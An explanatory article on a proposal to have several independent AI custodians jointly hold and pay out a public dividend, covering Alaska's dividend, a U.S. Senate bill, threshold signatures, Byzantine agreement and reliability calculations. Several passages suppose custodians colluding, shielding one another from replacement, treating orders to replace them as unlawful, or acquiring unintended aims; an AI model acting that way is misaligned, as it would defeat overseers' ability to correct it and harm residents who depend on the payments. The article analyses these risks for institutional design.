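# Splitting Dividend Enforcement Among Several Independent AI Custodians

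## What the custodians would hold, decide and guard against

Splitting dividend enforcement among AI custodians is a proposal for societies whose residents live mainly on a public dividend instead of wages. The dividend is a regular payment to every resident from a public fund, promised in a constitution or a law of equal rank. Several AI systems, built by different companies and hosted in different countries, would jointly hold the power to pay the dividend and to refuse its repeal. Each system is a custodian, and together they form the panel. The panel works under a mandate, a set of written rules on what the custodians must pay, to whom, and what they may never do. Having several custodians is meant to prevent any one of them from taking the money or the power. No government or laboratory has tested the arrangement as a whole.

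### Why a dividend might need guarding from its own government

Alaska has paid a public dividend since 1982, and its law protects the fund much better than it protects the payment. The Alaska Supreme Court explained the arrangement in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain mineral revenues into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund's principal may go only into income-producing investments, and nobody can spend it without another constitutional amendment. The income has no such protection and is governed by a statute, which sets aside 21 percent of the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years and assigns half of that to the dividend. The state divides the dividend equally among eligible residents.

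In May 2016 the legislature appropriated an estimated $1.362 billion under this formula. Governor Bill Walker used his line-item veto to cut this to $695.65 million. The legislature met in July and did not vote on an override, and each eligible Alaskan received $1,022, about half of what the appropriation would have given them. One sitting senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the constitution allowed the statutory transfer to run automatically, without being subject to a veto. The court disagreed and held that, without a further amendment, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding" like any other state programme.

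There is a respectable case for leaving the payment exposed in this way. Walker told the Associated Press (2017) that the cut was necessary to preserve future dividends, and the Alaska Department of Law, in *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto* (2017), linked the ruling to the state's attempts to resolve a fiscal crisis. The framers of Alaska's constitution had called the earmarking of revenue "a fiscal evil" because it takes spending decisions away from elected officials. This argument is much stronger where the dividend supplements a wage. If the dividend is most of a household's income, a veto that halves it removes more than a quarter of what the household lives on. Even then, a promise to pay more than the fund earns will eventually empty the fund, so a workable mandate needs a rule for bad years. Alaska's statute limits the amount available for distribution to the past year's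 net income plus the balance of the fund's earnings reserve.

Public dividends financed by AI have recently moved from speculation into draft legislation. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI offered ideas it called "intentionally early and exploratory". They included a public wealth fund, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Noema explained the reasoning behind such funds in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*: as machines produce more of the value and labour less, wealth goes to those who own the machines, and people who own no share of them fall behind. The British MP Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

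The most detailed text is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. AI companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts would have to issue new shares to the government until it held half of their equity. His office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual dividend could initially pay everyone in the country more than $1,000. Roll Call, in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), thought the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

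The bill has the same gap as Alaska's law. The fund's shares would be hard to touch, but the payments would depend on a vote in Congress. According to a summary of the bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the fund "will distribute 5 percent of its market value". But under the operative clause, the 5 percent is only "authorized to be appropriated", and in American budget law an authorisation releases no money until Congress passes an appropriation. Congress could also spend the money on health care, education or housing instead of direct payments.

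### The four jobs of a custodian

Closing that gap means giving someone the power to pay when the government of the day would prefer not to. That power has four parts, which existing funds usually assign to different bodies.

The first is holding the assets, meaning legal title to the fund's shares, bonds and cash or technical control over them. The holder has a good deal of influence over whether there is cash to pay the dividend. Under the U.S. Senate bill, for example, no distribution may require the fund to sell its shares. If the companies paid out little and the fund's managers chose not to sell, most of the 5 percent could go unpaid.

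A custodian must also interpret the mandate to decide who counts as a resident, how large this year's payment is, and which of two conflicting rules prevails. Alaska faced such a conflict with its first dividend plan. In 1980 its legislature decided to scale each dividend to the recipient's length of residence, but the United States Supreme Court ruled that the plan violated the equal protection guarantee of the federal constitution. A custodian that followed the 1980 formula exactly would therefore have made unconstitutional payments.

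Releasing the payment is more mechanical. In the cryptographic version of the proposal, a transfer needs a valid digital signature, and the key that produces the signature is split into key shares. Each custodian holds one share, which is useless alone.

The last job is refusing unlawful orders, such as an instruction to send the principal to the treasury or to suspend payments without the required constitutional amendment. Unlike the other three jobs, this one requires a custodian not to act. Nobody in Alaska had this job in 2016. The veto was lawful, and once it stood, no official had the authority to pay out the rest of the dividend.

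Alaska divides power over its dividend among several bodies. One corporation invests the fund, the Department of Revenue pays the residents, the legislature appropriates the money, the governor may veto and the courts interpret the law. These bodies act in sequence, and a failure at one step was enough to halve the payment. Under the custodian proposal, several custodians do the same job in parallel, and a set number of them must agree before anything happens.

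A single AI system that did all four jobs would be simpler, but it would be a single point of capture. Its maker could change its behaviour with a software update. Its host state, where the hardware stands, could seize the machines or give orders to the people who run them. An intruder would need to break into only one system. The system might also have acquired aims in training that its makers never intended. By any of these routes, whoever or whatever gained control would get the money, the means of paying it out, and the authority to decide what the rules mean. A captured custodian could interpret its own misuse of the fund as lawful and treat an order to replace it as one of the unlawful orders it has a duty to refuse.

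Adding members does not by itself solve this. The Senate bill would put its fund under a seven-member commission. No more than four members could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. However, the president would nominate all seven, choosing four from the Senate majority leader's lists and three from the House Speaker's. When one party holds those three offices, three allied politicians pick every member while staying within the party limit. All seven members also live under the same courts and police. Because the commission would also vote the fund's shares and place representatives on company boards, the Washington Examiner described its influence over the sector and the wider economy as "sweeping" in *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy*.

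This is why the custodian proposal insists on different makers and different host states. It applies the separation of powers, by which constitutions limit the damage one untrustworthy official can do instead of counting on a trustworthy ruler. No custodian needs to be perfect, provided that they do not all go wrong together. The proposal depends mainly on that condition. Systems from separate companies may have learned from similar data by similar methods, and they might coordinate without exchanging a message, by responding alike to the same circumstances.

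### Seven custodians, five signatures

For example, a $1 trillion fund might have seven custodians, five of whom would have to sign before any money moves or any payment rule changes. At the Senate bill's 5 percent annual rate, the fund would pay out $50 billion a year, or a little over $4 billion a month.

The example panel requires five signatures from seven custodians, which makes it a 5-of-7 threshold arrangement. In a t-of-n arrangement, any t of the n custodians can act together and fewer than t cannot. Five custodians that agree can therefore do anything the keys permit, including what the mandate forbids, and the other two cannot stop them. Three custodians can block any action by refusing to sign, because only four are left. The smallest group that can block an action is the blocking set, and its size is n − t + 1, here 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.

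The threshold and the size of the blocking set always add up to one more than the number of custodians, which is eight for a panel of seven. On a panel of fixed size, each signature added to the threshold therefore reduces by one the number of refusals needed to halt the dividend. If all seven had to sign, theft would require the whole panel, but any one custodian could halt the dividend. If four had to sign, it would take four custodians to misuse the fund and four to halt the dividend. A larger panel eases the trade-off. With nine custodians and a threshold of six, misuse takes six and a stoppage takes four. The best setting depends on how likely each kind of failure is, which is a question for reliability theory.

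These figures count custodians, and an attacker may control more than one. In the 5-of-7 panel, a state that hosted three custodians could use its police to stop every payment. A company whose software ran inside five of them could, in the worst case, misuse the fund alone. No state should host more than two, which requires at least four host states. Even then, two governments acting together could stop every payment.

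### Wrongful action and wrongful inaction

A panel can fail through wrongful action or wrongful inaction. Wrongful action is doing something the mandate forbids, such as transferring the principal to a favoured company or striking a group of residents from the rolls. In the example, this takes five custodians. Wrongful inaction is failing to do something the mandate requires, such as sending out a payment, replacing a defective custodian, or carrying out an amendment that the people have lawfully adopted. Three custodians are enough to cause it.

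Collusion can produce either failure. Custodians collude when enough of them coordinate to act against the mandate or to shield one another from correction. Shielding is easier. If replacing a custodian takes five signatures, three custodians can keep each other in place indefinitely without moving any money, and outsiders may find it hard to tell their refusals from honest caution.

Deadlock occurs when too few custodians agree, or can be reached, to carry out a required action. It can happen without bad intent. For example, the month's payment would fail if two custodians were offline and a third read the residence rules differently from the rest. Several custodians may also drop out together because of a shared-cause failure, a single event or flaw that disables or corrupts more than one of them at once. Examples include a bug in a software library they share and a court order that several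 allied states enforce on the same day.

For most things that people put under joint control, a stoppage is the safe outcome. If three keyholders refuse to open a vault, the gold is still inside. But a dividend is only useful if it arrives on time, so stopping it has the same effect as repealing it for the people who live on it. A household that has no wage and misses this month's payment can't buy food, even if a trillion dollars sits untouched in the fund.

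A hostile government can exploit this by paralysing three custodians, whether by seizing hardware, cutting network connections or tying up the operators in court. It can do so while leaving the dividend in the constitution and professing support for it, and it does not need to win a repeal vote, capture five custodians or steal anything. Something similar happened in Alaska, although the cut there was lawful and only partial. The principal was untouched and the statutory formula stayed on the books, but the payment fell by half. The legislature held no vote on overriding the cut. An override needed three-quarters of the members, so a little over a quarter could have let the cut stand even if there had been a vote.

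The difficulty goes beyond the choice of a number, because the same three refusals that would block an order to loot the fund would also block the monthly payment the custodians are meant to protect. A designer could set a lower threshold for routine payments than for changes to the rules, but there must also be a default for what happens to payments when the custodians do not decide. If the default is to pay nothing, every deadlock ends the dividend as a repeal would. If last month's payment repeats automatically, residents keep their income, but newborn children receive nothing, the dead stay on the list, and payments do not fall when the fund shrinks. Some mechanism also has to carry out the default without the custodians' signatures, and whoever controls that mechanism has a way around the panel.

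A further worry is that seven custodians who can together hold out against a legislature might amount to a sovereign, a person or body whose decision is final because no other body can overrule it in law or in practice. Whether they would is a question for political theory.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Since no such panel has ever operated, the evidence concerns its parts. Cryptographers can prove what four holders of key shares cannot do under stated assumptions, but they cannot prove whether a fifth will join them. Reliability theory shows how the chance of each failure changes with the threshold and with shared causes, but it requires failure rates that nobody has yet measured for custodians of this kind. Economic models show when custodians with interests of their own would gain by bargaining, shirking or colluding, but their accuracy depends on their assumptions about what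 an AI system is trying to obtain.

Experiments come closer to the proposed system because they test AI models. Researchers can check whether models from different makers make the same errors and whether AI systems side with each other against their overseers, but the models tested have never held a trillion dollars or faced a hostile state. Shared-key systems, and institutions that states divided among themselves or that vetoes brought to a halt, show how joint control breaks down under pressure when the stakes are real. People made the decisions in those cases, though, and AI custodians might do better or worse.

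## What threshold cryptography and agreement protocols prove

The 5-of-7 panel needs a way to split a key into seven pieces so that any five restore it and any four are useless. Ordinary locks can enforce the same kind of threshold, but it takes many locks and keys. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Seven custodians with a threshold of five would need 35 locks, one for every group of four that must be kept out, and 15 keys each. Shamir's scheme uses points on a curve instead of locks.

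### Splitting a key

Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. In general, t points determine a polynomial of degree t − 1, but fewer do not. Whoever sets up the scheme, called the dealer, sets the polynomial's value at x = 0 to the secret, picks the other coefficients at random, and gives each holder the polynomial's value at a different point.

For example, suppose the secret is 7 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The dealer draws the random coefficients 3 and 2, which gives the polynomial 7 + 3x + 2x². All arithmetic is modulo 17, so each value is replaced by its remainder after division by 17. At x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the polynomial equals 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72, so the five shares are 12, 4, 0, 0 and 4.

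To recover the secret, three holders multiply their shares by fixed weights and add the results. Holder i's weight is the product of j/(j − i) over the other two holders j. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 3, −3 and 1, and the sum is 3 × 12 − 3 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 24, which is 7 modulo 17. The weights depend only on which holders take part, so they can be public.

Now suppose that only holders 1 and 2 cooperate. They can work out that the secret is 24 plus holder 3's share, or equivalently 7 plus that share, modulo 17. But holder 3's share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16, and each would give a different secret. The two holders therefore know no more about the secret than they did before they received their shares, and a faster computer would not help them. In a real 5-of-7 panel, the polynomial would have degree four and the prime might have 76 digits, but the argument is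 the same.

Shamir also saw the trade-off between theft and stoppage. If every member must consent, he wrote, each member's veto "can paralyze the activities of the group". He suggested 2t − 1 holders for a threshold of t, so seven custodians would use a threshold of four. The custodians could then recover the key after losing any three shares, and the key would stay secret even if three others leaked.

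### Signing without assembling the key

Shamir imagined a company whose executives carry magnetic cards, each holding one share of the company's signature key. A machine rebuilds the key from any three cards, signs a cheque and destroys its copy. But the machine briefly holds the whole key, so anyone who has tampered with it can keep a copy, and a trillion-dollar fund would give thieves a strong reason to try.

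Threshold signatures remove it. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a well-documented example. FROST produces a Schnorr signature, whose main part is the number z = r + c × s, where s is the secret key, c is a number computed from the message and some public values, and r is a random number that the signer uses once. Since s is a weighted sum of the shares, each holder can compute a piece of c × s from its own share.

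In the toy example, let c be 2. Holder 1 computes 2 × 3 × 12 = 72, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 17. Holder 2 computes 2 × (−3) × 4 = −24, which leaves 10, and holder 3 gets 0. The pieces add up to 14, which is 2 × 7, although nobody has calculated the 7. If the holders sent these pieces openly, anyone could work back to the shares, so each holder first adds a random mask. With masks of 5, 9 and 6, they send 9, 2 and 6, and the sum of the masks serves as r. In FROST, the signers publish commitments to their masks in the first round and send their masked pieces in the second. A further calculation prevents a known kind of forgery by tying the masks to the message and the group of signers.

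The combined signature looks exactly like one person's. An attacker who controls t − 1 signers and the coordinator that collects the pieces still cannot forge it, provided that the underlying mathematical problem (the discrete logarithm) is hard. This does not guarantee that payments continue. Once the coordinator has chosen five signers, any one of them can spoil the attempt by refusing or by sending a malformed piece, and the coordinator must try again with a different five. The coordinator can also stop the dividend by never starting the signing process. Connolly and colleagues describe a variant without a coordinator, in which every signer sends its messages to all the others, and they point to an add-on protocol called ROAST that copes with disruptive signers.

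In a multi-signature wallet, the older alternative to threshold signatures, each party signs visibly with its own complete key, and the payment ledger releases money once it has counted enough valid signatures. *Resilient Custody of Crypto-Assets, and Threshold Multisignatures* (Di Nicola, Longo et al., 2020) compares the two methods. A multi-signature wallet needs a ledger that can count signatures, whereas any system that accepts ordinary signatures will accept a threshold signature. Threshold signers have to be online together, while multi-signature parties can sign days apart. A threshold signature also hides who signed, which protects privacy but weakens accountability.

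Signers have less need to be online at the same time than they used to. In Katz and Urban's *Honest-Majority Threshold ECDSA with Batch Generation of Key-Independent Presignatures*, the signers do the interactive work before they know what they will sign, and then each sends only one message. The preparation took about 1.3 milliseconds per signature and the signing about 80 microseconds, so computing time is no obstacle to a monthly dividend. Katz and Urban name Fireblocks, Dfns and Coinbase as commercial users of the technique, and Dfns alone hosts about ten million keys.

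### Making the key and renewing the shares

A dealer who creates the key could keep a copy and sign alone indefinitely. Connolly and colleagues note that the custodians have to trust the dealer to delete the key and cannot check that it did. Distributed key generation avoids this. Each custodian splits a random secret into seven shares, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. It then adds up the seven shares it holds. Because polynomials can be added, the totals are valid shares of the sum of the seven secrets. That sum is the panel's key, and no machine ever computes it. To catch a custodian that hands out inconsistent shares, the protocols use verifiable secret sharing, in which each custodian publishes disguised versions of its polynomial's coefficients so that recipients can check their shares against them.

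Time is the next problem. An attacker who needs five shares does not have to steal them all at once, and over decades it might break into one custodian after another. In 1995 Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, in *Proactive Secret Sharing*, showed how the holders can replace every share and leave the key unchanged. They add a random polynomial whose value at x = 0 is zero. In the toy example they might add 5x + x²:

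| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Amount added | 6 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| New share | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 3 |

The new shares of holders 1, 2 and 3 give 3 × 1 − 3 × 1 + 7 = 7, as before. A thief who combines holder 1's old share with the new shares of holders 2 and 3 gets 36 − 3 + 7 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 6 instead of 7. In the real protocol, each holder contributes its own random polynomial, so no single holder controls the change.

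If a secret has to last five years, refreshing the shares every week cuts the time an attacker has to collect enough of them from five years to one week. *Efficient Dynamic-Resharing "Verifiable Secret Sharing" Against Mobile Adversary* (Alon, Galil and Yung, 1995) allows the attacker to break into every custodian eventually, as long as it never holds too many at the same time.

For these guarantees, Herzberg and colleagues assumed that the attacker corrupts fewer than half of the holders in any period, that messages arrive on time, and that the holders erase their old shares. Their protocol would suit seven custodians with a threshold of four, of whom up to three could be corrupted. With a threshold of five, the honest custodians can use the key without help only if no more than two of the seven are corrupted. A refresh is also easy to get wrong. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel (2007), in *On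 Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes*, found attacks on one way of renewing shares and concluded that neither that method nor the main alternative was secure against an attacker that moves between holders.

Replacing a custodian works much like a refresh. Five current custodians each split their own share among the seven members of the new panel, and the new members combine what they receive using the same kind of weights as before. The public key does not change, so banks and registries don't need to update anything. The new panel can have a different size or threshold. Three refusals can block a replacement, as they can block the panel's other actions. Who should be able to order a replacement is a question for political theory.

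Threshold cryptography cannot ensure that a departing custodian deletes its share. As Shamir pointed out, a share is gone only when even its former holder can no longer access it. One old share is harmless after a refresh. But if five custodians from the same period all kept backups, those shares would still reconstruct the key, and no later refresh would help because refreshing doesn't change the key. A panel that replaced its machines every ten years would retire about seventy of them in a century. A long-lived panel therefore has to change its public key from time to time, even if nobody has broken the current one.

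### Keys that must last for centuries

Quantum computers are another reason to change the key. A large enough one could calculate the private key behind an ordinary Schnorr signature from the public key alone. Connolly and colleagues exclude protection against this attack from FROST's goals. Shamir's method is safe from quantum computers, because fewer shares than the threshold contain no information about the key.

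Replacements are at an early stage. In January 2026 the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a call for threshold schemes, set out in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026). Submitters must discuss how their scheme would recover from attackers that move between parties. By October 2026 NIST listed 60 preview write-ups but had not set deadlines for the full submissions with code. Three of the previews (Mithril, Quorus and TALUS) offer threshold versions of ML-DSA, NIST's main signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. Berwin D (2026) says in *Threshold Signatures Explained* that NIST will deprecate today's algorithms by 2030, but the article appeared on the site of Silence Laboratories, which sells replacements.

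Because an old share cannot be converted into a share of a quantum-resistant key, the custodians would have to generate a new key together and use the old one to sign a statement naming its successor. Every bank, registry and ledger that follows the panel's instructions would have to accept the statement before anyone could forge the old signature, because a forger could name a different successor. A panel that lasted three centuries would probably need several such changes, along with some 15,600 weekly refreshes.

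### Agreement among custodians that may lie

A valid threshold signature shows that at least five key shares were used to sign an order, but a second, conflicting order could also have been signed with five shares. Suppose two lists of residents circulate for the June payment, and one leaves out a province. An honest custodian will sign only one June list, but a dishonest one can sign both and tell its colleagues different things. Computer scientists call this behaviour a Byzantine fault and have worked out how many members a group needs to tolerate it.

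Suppose up to f of n custodians may lie or fall silent. The rest cannot wait for more than n − f answers, because the other f may never come. So n − f answers must be enough for a decision, and a group of that size is called a quorum. Any two quorums share at least n − 2f members. To guarantee that at least one shared member is honest, n − 2f must be greater than f, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

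For two liars, the formula gives seven custodians and a quorum of five. Any two groups of five out of seven share at least three members. At most two of those three are liars, so at least one is honest and will not sign both June lists. Six custodians would not be enough, because they could wait for only four answers, and two groups of four might share only the two liars. Fewer custodians would be enough if messages were signed and always arrived within a known time, but nobody can guarantee delivery times between states in conflict.

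By the same arithmetic, three liars can get both lists approved. They sign the full list with two honest custodians and the shortened list with the other two. Each list then has five signatures, although every honest custodian signed only once and followed the rules. The panel was supposed to be safe unless five members were corrupt, but three are enough if they can produce two versions of an order that both look lawful.

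The usual protocols prevent this by having the custodians vote twice, provided no more than two of them lie. One custodian proposes an order, and all of them announce which proposal they received. A custodian that sees five matching announcements votes to commit, and five such votes make the decision final. If the proposer goes silent, another custodian takes over and must carry forward any order that might already have become final. At least one honest custodian will know about that order because quorums overlap.

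These protocols cannot also guarantee a decision by a deadline. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that if messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement when even one participant may crash, even if no one lies. The others cannot tell a crashed participant from a slow one. If they wait, they may wait forever, and if they go ahead, the missing message may arrive and change the outcome. The proof shows that an unlucky order of deliveries can keep the group undecided indefinitely.

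The result has limited scope. Protocols that make some choices at random reach a decision with probability one, and many others do so once the network has behaved normally for long enough. Designers usually make sure that the group never reaches two conflicting decisions and accept that it may sometimes reach none. This is the right priority for most databases, but a dividend panel built this way may issue no June payment at all, though it will never issue two conflicting ones.

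### When the network between states is cut

A government that cuts its cables or filters traffic at the border can keep the custodians it hosts from reaching the others for months. If seven custodians are spread across four states, with no more than two in each, payments continue when one state drops off the network but stop when two do, even if all seven machines are still working.

A custodian in the smaller group must wait for the connection to return and then catch up with the others. It must keep a permanent record of what it has signed and refuse to sign anything that conflicts with that record. It must not assume that the missing custodians have failed and lower the threshold on its own side, because the custodians across the border could do the same, and the fund would then have two panels, each convinced that it was the only one left. A single threshold key removes this risk for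 signing, because four shares cannot produce a signature, but the risk remains for any fallback rule that works without the key.

The panel could soften the effect of a cut by signing several months of dated payment orders in advance and leaving them with the paying bank. Residents would keep receiving their income during the cut, but the panel could not withdraw an order if it found a mistake, and someone would have to stop the bank from paying early.

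An attacker who cuts the network or delays messages could also hold up a share refresh that relies on timely delivery, and so gain more time to collect shares. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, presents a refresh protocol that does not assume timely delivery and therefore withstands some of these attacks.

### Finding out who signed

If five custodians misuse the fund, the residents will want to know which five so they can replace them. A plain threshold signature does not show who signed. In FROST, each custodian's piece of the signature identifies its sender, and the custodians could publish these pieces after every payment. But conspirators would exchange their pieces in private and publish only the finished signature, leaving no public record of who signed.

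The conspirators could also frame innocent holders. In the toy example, holders 1, 2 and 3 can reconstruct the whole polynomial, not only the secret, so they can calculate that holders 4 and 5 have the shares 0 and 4. Any t holders can do the same. Once t holders have pooled their shares, a list of the key shares behind a signature therefore can't prove that any particular holder took part.

The simplest remedy combines the two methods. The paying bank would require both the panel's threshold signature and five ordinary signatures, made with keys that the custodians generated separately. Everyone could then see who approved each order, including a hostile host state, which might punish the operator of a custodian that signed. Cryptographers have also designed threshold signatures that hide the signers from the public but let the holder of a tracing key identify them, though someone must then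 safeguard that key.

It is harder to assign blame for inaction. Connolly and colleagues give a way to identify a signer that sends a false piece, but not one that refuses to take part. If the custodians post their messages on a blockchain, a missing message doesn't prove that the custodian failed to send it. Zyskind, Yanai and Pentland note in *Unstoppable Wallets* that the blockchain's operators may have censored it. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a custodian is blocking the dividend or its state has cut its cable.

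A custodian, or an employee with access to its machine, might also sell its key share. If the seller hands over the number itself, anyone can match it to its holder with public data. To avoid this, a careful seller hides the share in a device that accepts the missing shares and returns the key. Traceable secret sharing identifies whose shares such a device contains. Suppose a device in the toy example holds two shares and needs one more. An investigator enters a share for holder 3, then enters the same share increased by one, and compares the outputs. If the device contains the shares of holders 1 and 2, the output rises by 1. With holders 1 and 4 it rises by 15, and with holders 2 and 4 by 9. Each possible pair gives a different increase. Practical schemes must also handle devices that detect the test, and must produce evidence that the investigator could not have invented. Tracing does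 not catch a custodian that keeps its share and sells its signature.

### The limit of the proofs

A threshold signature does not show how many parties approved an order. Shamir suggested giving a company's president three shares, so that the president could sign alone where three ordinary executives would be needed. If one company secretly controlled five of the seven custodians, its signature would be as valid as one produced by five rivals in five countries. The security proofs assume that an attacker controls fewer than t holders, so they are not evidence that this is true.

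The proofs also do not cover what the signers believed they were signing. Katz and Urban assume that the coordinator is honest because it chooses the messages, and "meaningful security is not possible without this assumption" in their model. Connolly and colleagues allow a corrupt coordinator, but they advise every signer to check each message before signing it. Thieves have robbed multi-signature wallets by showing honest signers a false description of a transaction. The proofs do not cover software flaws either. According to Berwin D, flaws that researchers disclosed in some threshold-signing software affected more than fifteen wallet providers. Seven custodians running the same flawed library could all leak their shares to one intruder.

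In these proofs, a custodian is honest if it follows the protocol, even if it misreads the mandate. If five custodians learned from similar data and all concluded that the mandate excludes residents who are temporarily abroad, they would agree quickly, sign correctly and cut off people entitled to the money. None of them would count as faulty in the formula n ≥ 3f + 1.

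## Reliability theory: choosing the threshold when failures are shared

Political scientists defended duplicate guardians long before anyone proposed AI custodians. Martin Landau opened his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* with an emergency landing in which the pilot of his airliner used other parts of the aircraft to make up for a rudder problem. An airliner, Landau wrote, is "a very redundant system", which is why it performs reliably. Reformers of his day wanted to abolish government agencies whose work overlapped, and he replied that the overlap kept a service going when one agency failed. He also saw the separation of powers as a form of redundancy, with two legislative chambers, a veto, an override and courts that can strike down laws serving as backups for a government whose officials will sometimes fail.

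Spare engines protect against losing a function, while a second legislative chamber protects against unwanted action. An airliner that can fly on one of its four engines is a 1-of-4 arrangement, so it loses all power only if all four fail. A two-chamber legislature is a 2-of-2 arrangement, since a bill needs both chambers and either can stop it. A 5-of-7 panel lies in between and has to protect against both kinds of failure.

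The use of redundancy to make machines reliable goes back to 1956, when the mathematician John von Neumann wanted dependable results from a computer with thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the answer that most of them gave. Engineers soon saw that duplication also let them claim a level of reliability they could never have tested (Downer, *When Failure is an Option*, 2009). If one part has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing in a given period, two such parts have a 1-in-100-million chance of both failing. In *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, Lofgren (2022) argued that unreliable units could form a system "with any arbitrarily high reliability" if the Pentagon added redundancy.

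Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the parts fail independently, meaning that the failure of one does not change the chance that another fails. Independence is harder to believe of governments than of engines. For example, Congress can cut both food stamps and a tax credit for low earners in one budget. Yet Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011), describes an argument among legal scholars that running both programs makes poverty relief more reliable, since one should succeed or fail independently of the other.

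### Seven custodians that fail separately

Suppose each of the seven custodians has a 5 percent chance of becoming corrupt in a given year, and that they become corrupt independently. The 5 percent is only an illustration. The chance that exactly k of them are corrupt is C(7, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ, where p is 0.05 and C(7, k) is the number of ways to pick k custodians out of seven. Misuse of the fund takes five, so the chances for five, six and seven have to be added:

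- five corrupt: 21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95² = 0.00000592
- six corrupt: 7 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95 = 0.00000010
- all seven corrupt: 0.05⁷ = 0.0000000008

The total is about six in a million per year. Over a century, the chance of at least one such year is 1 − (1 − 0.00000603)¹⁰⁰, or 0.06 percent. A single custodian with the same 5 percent yearly risk would have a 99.4 percent chance of becoming corrupt during the century.

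The same formula gives the chance of a stoppage. If each custodian is unavailable 5 percent of the time, three or more are unavailable at once 0.38 percent of the time. That would interrupt about one monthly payment in 266, or one every 22 years. Many of those payments would only be late, because an outage of a few hours or days doesn't cancel a payment.

The century figure for corruption generously assumes that someone finds and replaces every corrupt custodian by the end of each year. If nobody does, corrupt custodians accumulate. After ten years, each custodian has a 40 percent chance of being corrupt, and the chance that at least five are corrupt is almost 10 percent. After 27 years, corrupt custodians are more likely to control the panel than a single custodian is to be corrupt, because too few honest members are likely to remain to stop the others. NASA found the same pattern in spacecraft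 electronics. Tripling the logic circuits of the Saturn V rocket's computer and taking a majority vote made them about twenty times as reliable over a 250-hour mission. On long enough missions, a tripled system that decides by majority becomes less reliable than a single one. Regular inspection and replacement therefore matter as much as the number of custodians.

### When a tenth of the corruption is shared

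Now suppose that a tenth of each custodian's 5 percent risk comes from a shared-cause failure that corrupts all seven at once, such as a flaw in a training method that every maker uses. Each custodian is exactly as trustworthy as before. The yearly chance that at least five are corrupt becomes

s + (1 − s) × B,

where s is the chance of the shared event, 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and B is the chance that five or more fail separately at the remaining rate of 4.5 percent. B is only 0.0000036, so the total is 0.5 percent, some 830 times the earlier figure. Over a century the risk is 1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰, which is 39 percent, against 0.06 percent when all failures were separate.

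The result depends almost entirely on s. If 1 percent of the corruption is shared, the century risk is about 5 percent. It stays below 1 percent only if no more than one part in 500 of each custodian's risk is shared. Researchers have begun to measure how often AI models from different makers make the same errors, and those measurements are a better guide to a panel's safety than any estimate of how good each custodian is.

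Engineers call this kind of calculation a beta-factor model. It is crude because it assumes that a shared cause corrupts either every custodian or none. It leaves out, for example, a flaw in a software library that only three custodians use. Such a flaw would not let anyone misuse the fund, but those three could stop the payments or protect each other from replacement.

The model also counts any five corrupt custodians as a theft, although all five would have to back the same forbidden order. Five custodians that went wrong for unrelated reasons might favour five different beneficiaries and never agree. Six in a million is therefore probably too high for separate failures. A shared cause is much more likely to push all the custodians in one direction, so this correction widens the gap between the two cases. The attack with conflicting orders described earlier is an exception, since it takes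 only three liars. At least three custodians are corrupt in 0.38 percent of years even if they fail separately, so a panel without a safe agreement protocol loses most of the benefit of its high threshold.

### What a higher threshold buys

The table applies the same 5 percent figures to different thresholds. The two middle columns give the yearly chance that enough custodians are corrupt to misuse the fund, and the last gives the share of time when too few are available to sign.

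| Signatures required | Misuse, separate failures | Misuse, a tenth shared | Too few available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 194 in a million | 0.51% | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 6 in a million | 0.50% | 0.38% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.1 in a million | 0.50% | 4.4% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.0008 in a million | 0.50% | 30% |

If failures are independent, each extra required signature makes misuse much rarer and stoppages more common. At six signatures, the panel would miss about one monthly payment every two years, and at seven it would miss almost one in three. If a tenth of the corruption is shared, the extra signatures cause the same stoppages but add almost no protection, so a designer who fears collusion gains very little by raising the threshold.

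This rough estimate of expected cost assumes that misuse loses the whole $1 trillion fund and that a stopped payment harms households by its face value. If the custodians fail independently, the expected cost is about $203 million a year for a threshold of four, $194 million for five and $2.2 billion for six. Four and five are almost equal, and anyone who thinks a missed payment does more harm than its face value would choose four. If a tenth of the corruption is shared, the expected cost is a little over $5 billion a year for a threshold of four or five. Halving the shared part would save about $2.5 billion a year, far more than any change of threshold could.

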